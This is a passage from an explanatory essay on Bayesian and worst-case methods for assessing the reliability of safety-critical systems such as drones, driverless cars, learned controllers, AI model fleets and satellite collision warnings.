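The flights are the same as before, so the whole improvement comes from the prior. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, argue that a probability of perfection is sometimes easier to defend than a tiny failure rate. By "perfection" they mean that the software will never fail in a specific environment, however long it runs. Anyone who claims a rate of one failure in a billion hours accepts that the software probably has faults, but claims that they cause failures incredibly rarely. The case for perfection can instead be that the design is simple enough for its makers to have got it right. A claim of perfection also suits systems with long lives. For a 99% chance of surviving 100 demands, a system needs a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per demand, and for 10,000 demands it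 needs about 1 in a million. Someone who is 99% sure that the system is perfect can be at least 99% sure that it will survive any number of demands.

That defence fits the drone badly. Motors and batteries fail, so p = 0 can describe at most the controller, which is a neural network and hardly a simple design. In their 2020 work on driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues focus instead on a car's simpler safety subsystems, which may not need machine learning and so could be verified by conventional methods.

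A track record could also support the belief. If a development method has produced a good system n times out of n, and the assessor started from a uniform prior about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give 0.9, and 98 give 0.99. But a "success" here is a system that turned out to be ultra-reliable, which people learn only after very long use. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry had not collected even basic evidence of this kind, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

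### The worst prior that fits

The uniform half of the prior is even harder to defend than the faultless half. It makes a faulty drone very unlikely to have a clean record, so a clean record looks like strong evidence of faultlessness. If faulty drones instead crashed on average once in 10,000 flights, 37% of them would pass the 10,000-flight test, and passing would be only weak evidence of faultlessness.

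Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this by having the assessor state only the beliefs that the evidence can support, such as a probability of one half that the system is faultless, and leave the rest of the prior open. Infinitely many priors fit those beliefs, and they form a credal set. The assessor updates all of them on the data and reports the most pessimistic result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution and traces the case with a single belief about faultlessness to work by Strigini and Povyakalo in 2013.

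For the drone, the calculation fits in a few lines. Suppose first that a faulty drone would have one particular crash rate, x. The clean record has probability 1 if the drone is faultless and (1 − x)ⁿ if it is faulty, and the two started out equally likely. The predictive crash probability is therefore

r(x) = x(1 − x)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − x)ⁿ).

A prior that spreads the faulty half over many rates gives a weighted average of the corresponding values of r(x), and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. So the worst prior puts the entire faulty half on whichever x makes r(x) largest. Writing u for nx, and approximating (1 − x)ⁿ by e⁻ᵘ, turns the formula into

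r ≈ (1/n) × u / (eᵘ + 1).

This is largest where (u − 1)eᵘ = 1, which gives u ≈ 1.278 and r ≈ 0.278/n. With 10,000 flights, the worst case is a faulty drone with a crash rate of 1.28 in 10,000. Such a drone would pass the test 28% of the time, so a drone that passes has a 22% chance of being faulty. Its predictive crash probability is 0.22 × 1.28 in 10,000, or about 2.8 in 100,000.

The worst fault is one that makes drones crash at an intermediate rate. The test would almost certainly have exposed a fault that caused crashes much more often, and one that caused them much less often would hardly matter.

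| Prior | Crash on the next flight | Any crash in the next 10,000 flights | 95% credible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Half faultless, half uniform | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20,000 | 0 |
| Half faultless, worst case for the rest | 2.8 in 100,000 | 17 in 100 | 2.9 in 10,000 |

The worst-case probability of failure on the next flight is 2,800 times the one from the half-uniform prior. It is still lower than the one from the uniform prior, so the belief in faultlessness helps somewhat. That belief does almost nothing to improve the credible bound, because the worst prior puts the faulty half of its probability just above whatever bound the developers want to claim.

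Each entry in the bottom row comes from a different prior. The worst fault for the next flight has a crash rate of 1.28 in 10,000, while the worst fault for the next 10,000 flights has a rate of 0.88 in 10,000. In 2020 Zhao and colleagues warned against reusing the worst prior for one question to answer another, because any resulting error is optimistic.

The method can also be too cautious to be useful. If the question is whether the drone is faultless, the worst prior assigns the half of its probability that covers a faulty drone to crash rates so close to zero that 10,000 clean flights are no evidence of faultlessness, and the probability of faultlessness stays at 0.5. Zhao and colleagues encountered this problem in 2015 and suggest that the assessor remove any plainly unbelievable priors still in the set. This has to happen before the assessor sees the test results, because removing priors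 that lead to unwelcome results would defeat the purpose.

### Driverless cars and later extensions

This method gives the figures of 69 million and 476 million fatality-free miles for driverless cars. The assessor's main belief is about whether the car meets an engineering goal, a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Under the worst prior, a car that meets the goal has exactly the goal rate, and a car that misses it has a rate just above the human one. An assessor who begins 90% sure that the car meets the goal has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. The fatality-free miles therefore have to be only about twice as probable for a car that meets the goal as for one that misses it, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who begins 10% sure needs them to be 171 times as probable, which takes 476 million. Neither assessor can claim a death rate below the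 goal, however far the cars drive, because neither stated a belief about lower rates.

The saving in miles disappears once deaths occur. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles would support a claim of slightly better than human safety after 43 deaths. The classical method requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 79 billion, even for the assessor who began 90% sure.

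They also studied a car that moves to a new city, which is mathematically the same as a software update. Suppose the car has driven 69 million clean miles in the old city. An assessor who is 99% sure that it will be at least as safe in the new one needs another 19 million clean miles there. An assessor who is only 80% sure needs 170 million, more than the old city required in the first place. Beyond a certain point, extra clean miles in the old city even increase the number needed in the new one, because such a good record makes it more likely that the old city was exceptionally easy. The drone's developers can use the same reasoning to work out how many new clean flights they need after retraining, depending on how sure they are that the old flights still count.

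Salako and Muhammad's 2025 solution covers any number of stated beliefs and records with or without failures. In their comparison, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 demands without a failure to claim a 99% chance of handling the next 46. The number rises to 46,861 if the assessor specifies only how much probability that prior gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With only two such ranges, a single failure reduces the worst-case chance of future success to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it. Salako and Muhammad defend this result on the grounds that the assessor has stated nothing that rules out a terrible system.

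*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends this work to the quality of the records. It considers a car's safety monitor, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Many logs record only that a failure happened, not which type it was. Counting all failures together and applying the worst-case method to the total can be dangerously optimistic, though it may seem cautious. Suppose the assessor's stated beliefs allow for a good monitor that never raises false alarms, and one failure occurs. If the log omits the type of failure, the worst-case confidence recovers after enough clean operation. If the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, this rules out that good monitor, and the worst-case confidence falls to zero permanently unless the assessor states a minimum rate for each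 type of failure. Even then, recovery can take about 1,000 times as many successes as the cruder analysis suggests.

The same paper tests the assumption that trials are independent. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, worst-case confidence first rises as the clean record grows, then falls towards zero. A very long clean run could mean that the monitor is good, or that conditions were easy throughout. The drone's developers would face the same doubt if they had made all 10,000 flights in one calm summer.

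### A guarantee for a learned controller

In these examples, the unknown is a single failure rate. A learned controller can also have a posterior over whole models of the machine it controls. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (Leung and Paré, 2025) derives a safety guarantee from such a posterior.

A port-Hamiltonian model describes a machine by the energy it stores and the routes by which energy moves between its parts, leaves through friction or enters through the motors. Engineers often know the routes but not the Hamiltonian, the function that gives the stored energy in each state. Leung and Paré learn this function from noisy measurements with a Gaussian process, a method that returns a probability distribution over functions instead of a single best fit.

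A safety filter then stands between an ordinary controller and the motors. At each moment it changes the controller's command as little as possible, subject to a condition that keeps the machine inside a safe region. Nobody knows the true energy function, so the filter enforces the condition for a whole range of plausible ones. The designer chooses two allowances. One, η₁, is the posterior probability that the stored energy lies outside the range that the filter uses to draw the safe region. The other, η₂, is the posterior probability that the machine's motion lies outside the range that the filter uses to predict where it will go. If the true function lies inside both ranges, an ordinary deterministic proof shows that a machine that starts in the safe region never leaves it. The probability of being outside at least one range is at most the sum of the allowances, which gives

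π(θ : the system stays safe at all times | D) ≥ 1 − (η₁ + η₂).

With allowances of 0.05 each, the guarantee is 0.90. This means that under parameters making up at least 90% of the posterior, every run from a safe start is safe for ever, not that nine runs in ten are safe. Under the other parameters, the theorem gives no guarantee, and the machine might fail every time. For the owner of 1,000 drones with the same controller, a guarantee of 0.90 in Leung and Paré's sense is compatible with a 10% chance of losing all of them, whereas a 10% chance of failure per drone would mean losing about 100.

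Leung and Paré tested the filter on a simulated mass on a spring, with a controller that would break the limits without the filter. They learned the energy function from only 25 noisy observations. With allowances of 0.05, the filter kept the mass well inside the limits. With allowances of 0.5, it gave the controller much more freedom, but the guaranteed probability of safety was 1 − (0.5 + 0.5), or zero.

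### Whose belief the prior states

The 0.90 is a degree of belief, but it is not obvious whose. The Gaussian process is part of the filter's software, and Leung and Paré set its main parameters by fitting them to the measurements, so it is possible that nobody ever believed the resulting prior.

Researchers commonly treat the prior as the initial uncertainty of an AI agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. The designer builds this prior into the agent. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that such a prior helps determine what the agent does, so it is part of the algorithm being evaluated and cannot also be the standard for evaluating it. They instead take the prior to be the designer's uncertainty, and allow that it could be a third party's.

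The objection applies to any guarantee that a system computes from its own posterior. Suppose the drone's software has a prior that wrongly treats severe gusts as extremely rare. That mistake will lead it both to choose routes that are dangerous in gusts and to calculate a low probability of crashing on them. An engineer who knows the local weather would calculate a much higher probability for the same routes. If the designers have examined the prior and would accept it as their own, the system's calculation matches theirs, and the result is at least somebody's degree of belief.

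Marklund and colleagues also separate two sources of a designer's uncertainty. Empirical uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about how the world behaves. Specification uncertainty remains even when there is no empirical uncertainty, because writing down precisely how the world works, or what people want, takes time and effort that the designer has not yet spent. They attribute all uncertainty about the designer's preferences to specification uncertainty. For the drone, more flights would reduce uncertainty about gusts, but the developers would still have to work out whether a hard landing in a field should count as a crash.

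### When data settle the matter, and what calibration can check

Disagreements between priors matter less as failures accumulate. If the drone crashes on flight 10,001, the predictive crash probability for developers with the uniform prior rises from 1 in 10,002 to 2 in 10,003. For those who put half their prior on a faultless controller, it rises from 1 in 100 million to the same 2 in 10,003, because the crash rules out a faultless controller and leaves only the uniform half of their prior.

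More generally, two people who both give some weight to crash rates near the true one will come to agree as flights accumulate, but someone whose prior excludes the true rate will never reach it. Littlewood and Strigini observe that Bayesian and classical answers usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is extremely strong. Agreement is slow for safe systems because crashes, the informative events, are rare. At a true rate of one crash per million flights, the developers would wait a million flights on average for the crash that settles their argument. Conservative Bayesian inference converges even less readily, since it uses a new worst-case prior for every record. In Salako and Muhammad's 2025 comparison, the gap between results from the worst-case and uniform priors narrowed from about tenfold with no failures to about fivefold with nine, and then levelled off.

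A record of past forecasts might show which prior is right when the data cannot. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Checking calibration tests beliefs against observed frequencies, which can expose a bad prior. For example, the uniform prior implies that half of all drone models with 10,000 clean flights will crash within the next 10,000. Under that prior, the odds are about a million to one against 20 unrelated models of this kind all completing another 10,000 flights without a crash, so an industry that saw this happen should stop using the uniform prior.

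But those same 200,000 flights would do little to support the forecast of 1 in 100 million. If the drones really crashed once in a million flights, 100 times more often than forecast, there would still be an 82% chance of seeing no crashes. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is less than ten times the forecast would take about 30 million flights without a crash. Good calibration on common events, such as hard landings, doesn't show that the crash forecast is accurate, because the faults that cause rare crashes may have nothing to do with those events.

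Leung and Paré ran a check of this kind. They repeatedly drew new measurement noise, retrained the model on 20 observations and counted how often the filtered system broke its limits, for many settings of the two allowances. Violations became more common as the total allowance rose, as expected. But the observed rate matched the stated bound less closely at the small allowances a safety engineer would choose than at large ones. The experiment used only one simulated spring, so it tested the guarantee over repeated datasets for a single system, much as a frequentist would test a confidence bound.

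Simulation makes it practical to run huge numbers of trials. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had eased the limits they described in 1993, and denied having set a fixed limit on the reliability that anyone could demonstrate. They added that the doubt then moves elsewhere. For example, a billion simulated flights can test a forecast of 1 in 100 million for the simulated drone, but someone still has to judge whether the simulated weather resembles real weather and whether the scoring program detects every crash.

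## One number or two: averaging chance and belief together

With the uniform prior, the drone's developers can report a 1 in 10,002 probability that the next flight will crash. This number is an average over the posterior, so it mixes chance with belief. They can also report the two separately, by saying they are 95% sure that the crash rate is below 3 in 10,000. The choice hardly matters for one flight but can matter a great deal for a large fleet.

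### Probability of frequency

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave engineers separate words for chance and belief. They break risk into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Because "likely" can refer to either chance or belief, they use "frequency" for how often something happens in repeated trials, which may be imaginary, and "probability" for a person's degree of confidence. In their terms, the developers' posterior over crash rates is a "probability of frequency".

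They also reject the definition of risk as probability times consequence, because it can give a rare disaster the same score as a common nuisance. They define risk as a curve showing how often losses of each size or larger occur. Since those frequencies are uncertain, the full description is a family of curves, each with a level of confidence. Kaplan (1981), in *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations*, concludes that engineers should replace uncertain numbers with probability distributions and do their arithmetic on those.

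The nuclear risk analyst George Apostolakis argued in *Science* in 1990 that safety assessment needs only one concept of probability, degree of belief. On this view, a crash rate is an unknown quantity in a model of the world, like an unknown temperature. Suppose an engineer says that a drone with a crash rate of 1 in 100 has a 1 in 100 chance of crashing tomorrow. That is a belief that depends on the model. If the engineer also assigns a 1% probability to the crash rate being 1 in 100, that is a belief about the model's parameter. Because both probabilities are degrees of belief, the engineer can multiply and add them.

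Apostolakis still separated the model of the world from the analyst's knowledge of its parameters, so his calculations have the same two layers as Kaplan and Garrick's. He disagrees with them mostly about what the layers mean. Neither position implies that a decision-maker needs only the average.

### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose the operators of Fleet A know from long service that it crashes on 1 flight in 10,000. Fleet B has had a software update since its test flights. Its operators believe there is a 1% chance that the update put a fault into every drone, which would crash 1 flight in 100. Without the fault, Fleet B never crashes. Its averaged crash probability is

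0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

which is 1 in 10,000, the same as Fleet A's.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Crash on one flight | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average number of crashes in 10,000 flights | 1 | 1 |
| At least one crash in 10,000 flights | 63% | 1% |
| At least 50 crashes in 10,000 flights | practically 0 | 1% |
| Two drones sent on the same job both crash | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
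| Crash on the next flight after 500 clean ones | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Crash on the next flight after one crash | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

The two fleets have the same chance of losing a drone on a single flight, but their risks differ over many flights. Over 10,000 flights, Fleet A will probably lose a drone or two. Fleet B will almost certainly lose none, but has a 1% chance of losing around a hundred.

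The 63% and the 1% come from doing the same two steps in opposite orders. At a known crash rate p, the chance of at least one crash in n flights is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Fleet B, the operators should calculate this chance for each possible crash rate and then average the results, which gives 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1, or 1%. If they average the crash rates first and put 1 in 10,000 into the formula, they get 63%, which is correct for Fleet A but far too high for Fleet B. Following Kaplan's advice to carry the distribution through the calculation prevents this mistake.

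Using the average crash rate can overstate or understate the risk, depending on the question. By Jensen's inequality, uncertainty about a shared crash rate can only raise the chance of no crashes above the figure calculated from the average rate, so the average overstates the chance of at least one crash. But it makes 50 crashes look impossible and overstates the value of a backup. Sending a second drone on the same job reduces the chance of total failure by a factor of 10,000 in Fleet A but only 100 in Fleet B.

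Fleet B's operators would also learn much more from further testing. If the updated drones make 500 flights without a crash, the averaged crash probability falls about 150-fold, because a fault that crashes 1 flight in 100 would probably have caused a crash by then. Fleet A's operators would learn nothing from the same flights because they already know their crash rate.

### Copies of one AI model

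Fleet B could lose a hundred drones because they all share the fault. In a third fleet of 10,000 drones, each drone has an independent 1% chance of a manufacturing fault that crashes 1 flight in 100. If each drone flies once, this fleet behaves like Fleet A, with a 63% chance of at least one crash and less than a 0.1% chance of more than five. The figures "1%" and "1 in 100" describe both the shared fault and the individual ones, so an analyst who reports them also has to say which kind of fault they describe. *Formalisms for Handling Phenomenological Uncertainties* (Kaplan, 1993) accordingly lists variability as a separate concept from probability and frequency.

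Copies of one AI model are like Fleet B because they all run on the same weights, the numbers that training produces. Any uncertainty about those weights therefore applies to every copy at once. Running a million copies averages out the chance variation between them, but not a fault they share. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, note that a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies may respond differently to the same input, but they have the same probability of getting it wrong.

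Fleets A and B each average one crash in 10,000 flights, so an insurer should charge them the same premium. But to be 99.9% sure of covering the claims, the insurer needs enough money for five crashes in Fleet A and about 113 in Fleet B.

The size of the loss also depends on how many drones fly at once. If Fleet B flies one drone at a time and its operators ground it after the first crash, they can lose at most one drone. If 10,000 drones take off together, there is a 1% chance that around a hundred crash before anyone can react. An AI developer who releases a model to all users on the same day is in the same position as an operator who launches every drone together. A gradual release would expose a fault like Fleet B's while few copies are running. It gives much less protection against a fault that stays hidden until some later condition triggers it in every copy, like the one in the program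 that couldn't handle 29 February.

### Clustered failures in recent tests

Two studies from 2026 show how an average can hide clustered failures in learned systems. In the first, the failures cluster by driving conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a neural network that detects objects in images from cars. It found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65.3%. The large sample makes this estimate look very precise. Herd and colleagues then divided the images by weather and light and estimated the detection rate in each situation, starting from a uniform prior.

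| Situation | People in the images | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All images together | 24,650 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 0.250 |

The detector found only five of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. An engineer looking only at the overall rate could not have noticed this, because these people make up less than 0.1% of the sample. If the detector had missed all 22, the overall rate would have fallen only from 0.6532 to 0.6530.

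Herd and colleagues also recombined the situations into one estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs. The average was again 0.653, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty, as if the estimate were based on about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. The extra uncertainty comes from the situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs.

The division into situations also has limits. Herd and colleagues point out that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night, and that the estimate leaves out any condition nobody has thought of. Twenty-two people is also a very small sample, and some may have been in the same image.

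Failures can cluster this way even when no parameter is uncertain. If engineers knew the detection rate in fog exactly, every car in a town would still meet the fog on the same morning. A fleet can therefore suffer many failures at once from well-understood shared conditions as well as from an unknown shared fault.

The second study, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tests language models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter score, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest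 Questions*). The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score.

The small size of the drop is evidence that errors cluster. Any imperfect model does worse when it has to get all 16 answers right, so a drop alone would not show clustering. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, got 97.8% of single tries right and passed 92.4% of families. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families, just as Fleet B's crashes are concentrated in the 1% of cases where the fault exists. In the families it failed, an average of 4.6 of the 16 answers were wrong, compared with 1.2 if its errors had been random.

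So someone who relies on the 97.8% will get right answers more often than expected on most kinds of question, and far less often on a few. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, while *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Wrong answers were therefore at least about twice as common on questions with images as on those without. These percentages do not carry over to everyday use, because each family started from a question that at least one model had already got wrong.

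Trying each question once cannot reveal this structure. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), two models had first-run scores too close to tell them apart. Over repeated runs, GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 problems every time, while GPT-6-Sol solved only 16 in all three runs.

### The case for averaging

Expected-utility theory gives the strongest reason to rely on the average. It assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good the outcome is, and recommends the action with the highest utility on average. If a hospital sends one urgent sample by a drone with crash rate p, the expected utility is (1 − p) U(safe) + p U(crash). Since p appears only to the first power, averaging over the posterior just replaces it with its mean, p̄:

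expected utility = (1 − p̄) U(safe) + p̄ U(crash).

Only the average of the posterior affects the result. If the hospital paid extra to use Fleet A instead of Fleet B, the chance that the sample arrives would be the same. The average is also enough for many flights, provided that the total loss is the sum of the losses from each flight and nobody can change the plan along the way.

The harm from crashes is often not proportional to their number. A company that could absorb five crashes but would go bankrupt after a hundred should prefer Fleet A. This choice follows from expected-utility theory, in which the company averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, and those depend on how many drones it loses. Averaging the crash rates first is a shortcut that works only in simple cases, such as when each crash adds the same amount of harm.

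A more serious objection is that the 1% is itself uncertain. If engineers' estimates of the chance of a fault range from 0.1% to 5%, Fleet B's averaged crash probability ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000, while Fleet A's stays at 1 in 10,000. Many people would prefer Fleet A for this reason alone. Daniel Ellsberg described the same preference in 1961, noting that people would rather bet on drawing a ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No single set of probabilities for the unknown urn can justify this, since red and black cannot both have a probability below one half.

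A defender of averaging can reply that such people turn down bets that are just as good by their own standards. That is a good reply to someone betting their own money on their own beliefs, but it is much less convincing for a regulator, who exposes other people to the risk and may have no good reason to choose 1% over 5%. The average can even fall when the data become vaguer. Some regulators still compare mean values with their limits.

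The two-part claim suits an inspector who must decide whether there is enough evidence that a design meets a fixed limit, but it can mislead even more than the average. At 99% confidence, Fleet B's operators can claim a crash rate of zero, which makes their fleet look safer than Fleet A, but at 99.9% they can claim only a rate of 1 in 100, which makes it look far less safe. An inspector who uses a two-part claim should therefore also ask how bad the system could be if the claim is false.

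Operators need the full probability distribution over crash rates to decide whether to launch a whole fleet, rely on backups or pay for more tests. They can calculate the average and every two-part claim from this distribution, but they can't recover the distribution from the average or a single two-part claim. For example, an average of 1 in 10,000 guarantees only 99% confidence that the crash rate is no higher than 1 in 100. The average alone can't guarantee a lower limit at that confidence in general, because a 1% chance of a rate of 1 in 100, as in Fleet B, is enough to produce the same average.

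### From a claim and its doubt to one number

Safety engineers often need to turn a two-part claim about one component into a single number for a calculation about the whole system. Bishop and colleagues took up the problem because of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that its protection software would fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. At one stage the argument seemed to be that they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, so they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure.

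To see when such reasoning works, suppose an assessor believes with probability 1 − δ that the failure probability is at most ε, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic prior that fits this belief puts the whole 1 − δ on exactly ε, and the whole δ on a system that fails every time. The averaged failure probability is then

(1 − δ) × ε + δ × 1 = ε + δ − εδ.

Someone who is 99% sure that a failure probability is below 1 in 100,000 can therefore claim only a worst-case figure of about 1 in 100. Strengthening the claim to one in a billion would make almost no difference, because nearly all of the 1 in 100 comes from the 1% doubt. To support a single figure of 1 in 1,000 with a claim of 1 in 10,000, the assessor would have to be 99.91% sure of that claim. A single figure of one in a million requires a doubt below one in a million, which is hard to justify for any argument made by people.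 The doubt has to be a degree of belief, so a confidence bound alone cannot supply it.

Bishop and colleagues concede that the result is too pessimistic to be useful before testing. A little testing improves it greatly, because a single success rules out a system that always fails. In one of their examples, an assessor is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 5 in 10,000, which gives a single figure of 105 in 10,000. After 50 demands without a failure, the figure falls to 5.7 in 10,000. The worst remaining possibility is then a system that fails about once in 50 demands, and the assessor gives it little weight.

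If the drone's developers were 99% sure of a crash rate below 1 in 100,000 before their test flights, the 10,000 clean flights would reduce their figure from 1 in 100 to about 1.04 in 100,000. They must have based the 99% on other evidence, such as the design, to avoid counting the flights twice. As with the driverless cars, more clean flights could never bring the figure below 1 in 100,000 unless the developers also stated a belief about lower rates.

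Like Zhao and colleagues, Bishop and colleagues warn against reusing a worst-case figure to answer a different question, such as the chance of surviving many demands. Before any testing, a worst-case figure of 1 in 100 per flight, reused this way, would make at least one crash in 10,000 flights practically certain. Under the two-part claim, with 99% confidence in a crash rate below 1 in 100,000, that chance is at most about 10%. About 9 percentage points come from ordinary bad luck at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and the other 1 comes from the possibility that every flight crashes.

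## Why poorer data can make a system look safer

When a safety rule compares an averaged failure probability with a fixed limit, a dangerous system can pass because the data about it are poor. The clearest example comes from satellite operators, who use their uncertainty about position to calculate a probability of collision.

### Collision warnings in orbit

When two objects in orbit are about to pass close to each other, analysts use tracking data to predict how far apart they will be at their closest point. The measurements contain errors, so the analysts put a bell-shaped probability distribution around the predicted position and calculate how much of it lies within the objects' combined radius. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) describes this "probability of collision" as the standard measure. If it reaches 1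 in 10,000, operators typically act, for example by moving the satellite.

Let R be the combined radius, m the predicted miss distance and σ (sigma) the uncertainty about position in each direction. If σ is much larger than R, the probability of collision is about

(R² / 2σ²) × e^(−m²/2σ²).

Suppose R is 10 metres and the analysts predict a direct hit, so that m = 0 and the formula reduces to R²/(2σ²). The probability is 1 in 200 if σ is 100 metres, but 1 in 2 million if σ is 10 kilometres, even though the analysts predict a direct hit in both cases.

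*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) describes the same effect for predicted misses. The last column of this table uses its figures for a miss of five times the combined radius, which is 50 metres here.

| Uncertainty about position | Predicted direct hit | Predicted miss of 50 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 16 metres | 1 in 6 | 1 in 480 |
| 35 metres | 1 in 25 | 1 in 68 |
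| 200 metres | 1 in 800 | 1 in 830 |
| 1.6 kilometres | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 51,000 |
| 10 kilometres | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million |

For the 50-metre miss, the probability is low when σ is small because precise data show that the objects will miss. It peaks when σ is about 35 metres. As σ increases further, the probability falls because the distribution covers such a large area that very little of it lies on the target. Aerospace engineers call this fall probability dilution.

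The computed probability is highest for a predicted direct hit, where it equals R²/(2σ²). With a limit of 1 in 10,000, this maximum falls below the limit once σ passes about 700 metres, and beyond that point no tracking data can trigger the alarm.

The alarm also misses some collisions when σ is smaller. Suppose the objects are heading for a direct hit. Measurement errors scatter the predictions around zero, and the computed probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and R²/(2σ²). With σ at 100 metres, the upper end is 1 in 200, so the probability falls below the limit of 1 in 10,000 in 2% of cases. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) found the same 2% in 10,000 simulated predictions. An operator who took the limit to mean that the alarm misses one collision in 10,000 would be wrong by a factor of 200. With σ at 500 metres,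 the alarm misses half of all direct hits.

Such uncertainties are common. Balch and colleagues report that they are usually hundreds of metres, and can reach kilometres when a pass is predicted more than a week ahead. The researchers also examined a threshold used by NASA's analysts, who treated a pass as high risk if its collision probability was above 4.4 in 10,000. This threshold flags 91% of direct hits when σ is ten times the combined radius, 65% at 20 times and none beyond about 34 times.

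The arithmetic would be right if the uncertainty were real variation in the satellite's path. Balch and colleagues imagine two satellites that will collide unless one changes course. One is tumbling, so it can only fire its thruster in a random direction. A stronger random push makes a collision less likely, but recalculating the same path from worse data does not.

### The false confidence theorem

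Balch and colleagues argue that the problem affects every method that describes uncertainty about parameters with a probability density. Let π(A | D) be the posterior probability of a proposition A about the parameters, such as "the satellites will miss". Assume that the parameters are continuous and that, for practically every dataset, the posterior density has a finite maximum height. The theorem then states that for any true θ, and any α and q between 0 and 1, there is a proposition A that is false at θ and for which

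P(π(A | D) ≥ 1 − α | θ) ≥ q.

For example, if α is 0.01 and q is 0.99, some false proposition has a posterior probability of at least 99% in at least 99% of datasets.

The proof is short:

1. The maximum height of the posterior density varies from dataset to dataset. Choose a number η (eta) that it stays below in at least a share q of them.
2. Draw a region B around the true θ, small enough that its volume is α/η.
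3. The posterior probability of B is at most its volume times the maximum height. In a share q of datasets, that is at most (α/η) × η = α.
4. Let A be the proposition that θ lies outside B. It is false, and in those datasets its posterior probability is at least 1 − α.

Balch and colleagues blame additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a proposition and its opposite add up to one. Poor data give little reason to believe in a collision, but additivity then requires a strong belief that there will be no collision. They propose to drop the rule and require instead that a measure of belief, Bel, satisfies

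P(Bel(A | D) ≥ 1 − α | θ) ≤ α, for every α and every A that is false at θ.

Under the Martin–Liu validity criterion, a false proposition receives a belief of 99% or more in at most 1% of datasets.

Ordinary confidence regions meet the criterion if analysts read them cautiously. With a 99% confidence region, they assign a belief of 0.99 to any proposition that holds throughout the region and zero to every other proposition. A false proposition then gets a belief of 0.99 only if the region misses the true θ, which happens in at most 1% of datasets. With poor data, "collision" and "no collision" can both have a belief of zero.

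For satellites, this leads to a rule in which analysts draw a confidence region around each object's predicted position, and the operator moves the satellite if the regions overlap. If the regions extend to four standard deviations and the analysts have described the measurement errors correctly, the rule misses at most 0.227% of true collision courses, however poor the tracking.

### The Bayesian reply

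A Bayesian can reply that a low probability of collision is correct when little is known, because space is large and satellites are small. Hejduk and colleagues compare this to two cars parked somewhere in a large car park. They are probably not next to each other, even if nobody has looked.

Carpenter and colleagues give a rough estimate of the probability of a collision before any tracking. Analysts examine only objects due to pass through a set volume around the satellite. If every position in that volume is equally likely, the probability is typically about one in a million. When σ is 10 kilometres, the computed probability of 1 in 2 million is still close to this starting value because the tracking data have added very little information.

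If the prior is right, poor data do not lower the probability on average either, because the computed probabilities average one in a million whatever the quality of the tracking. Precise tracking moves most of them to practically zero and a few close to one, while poor tracking leaves them all near one in a million. So poor data make a satellite on a collision course look safer, and any other satellite look slightly less safe.

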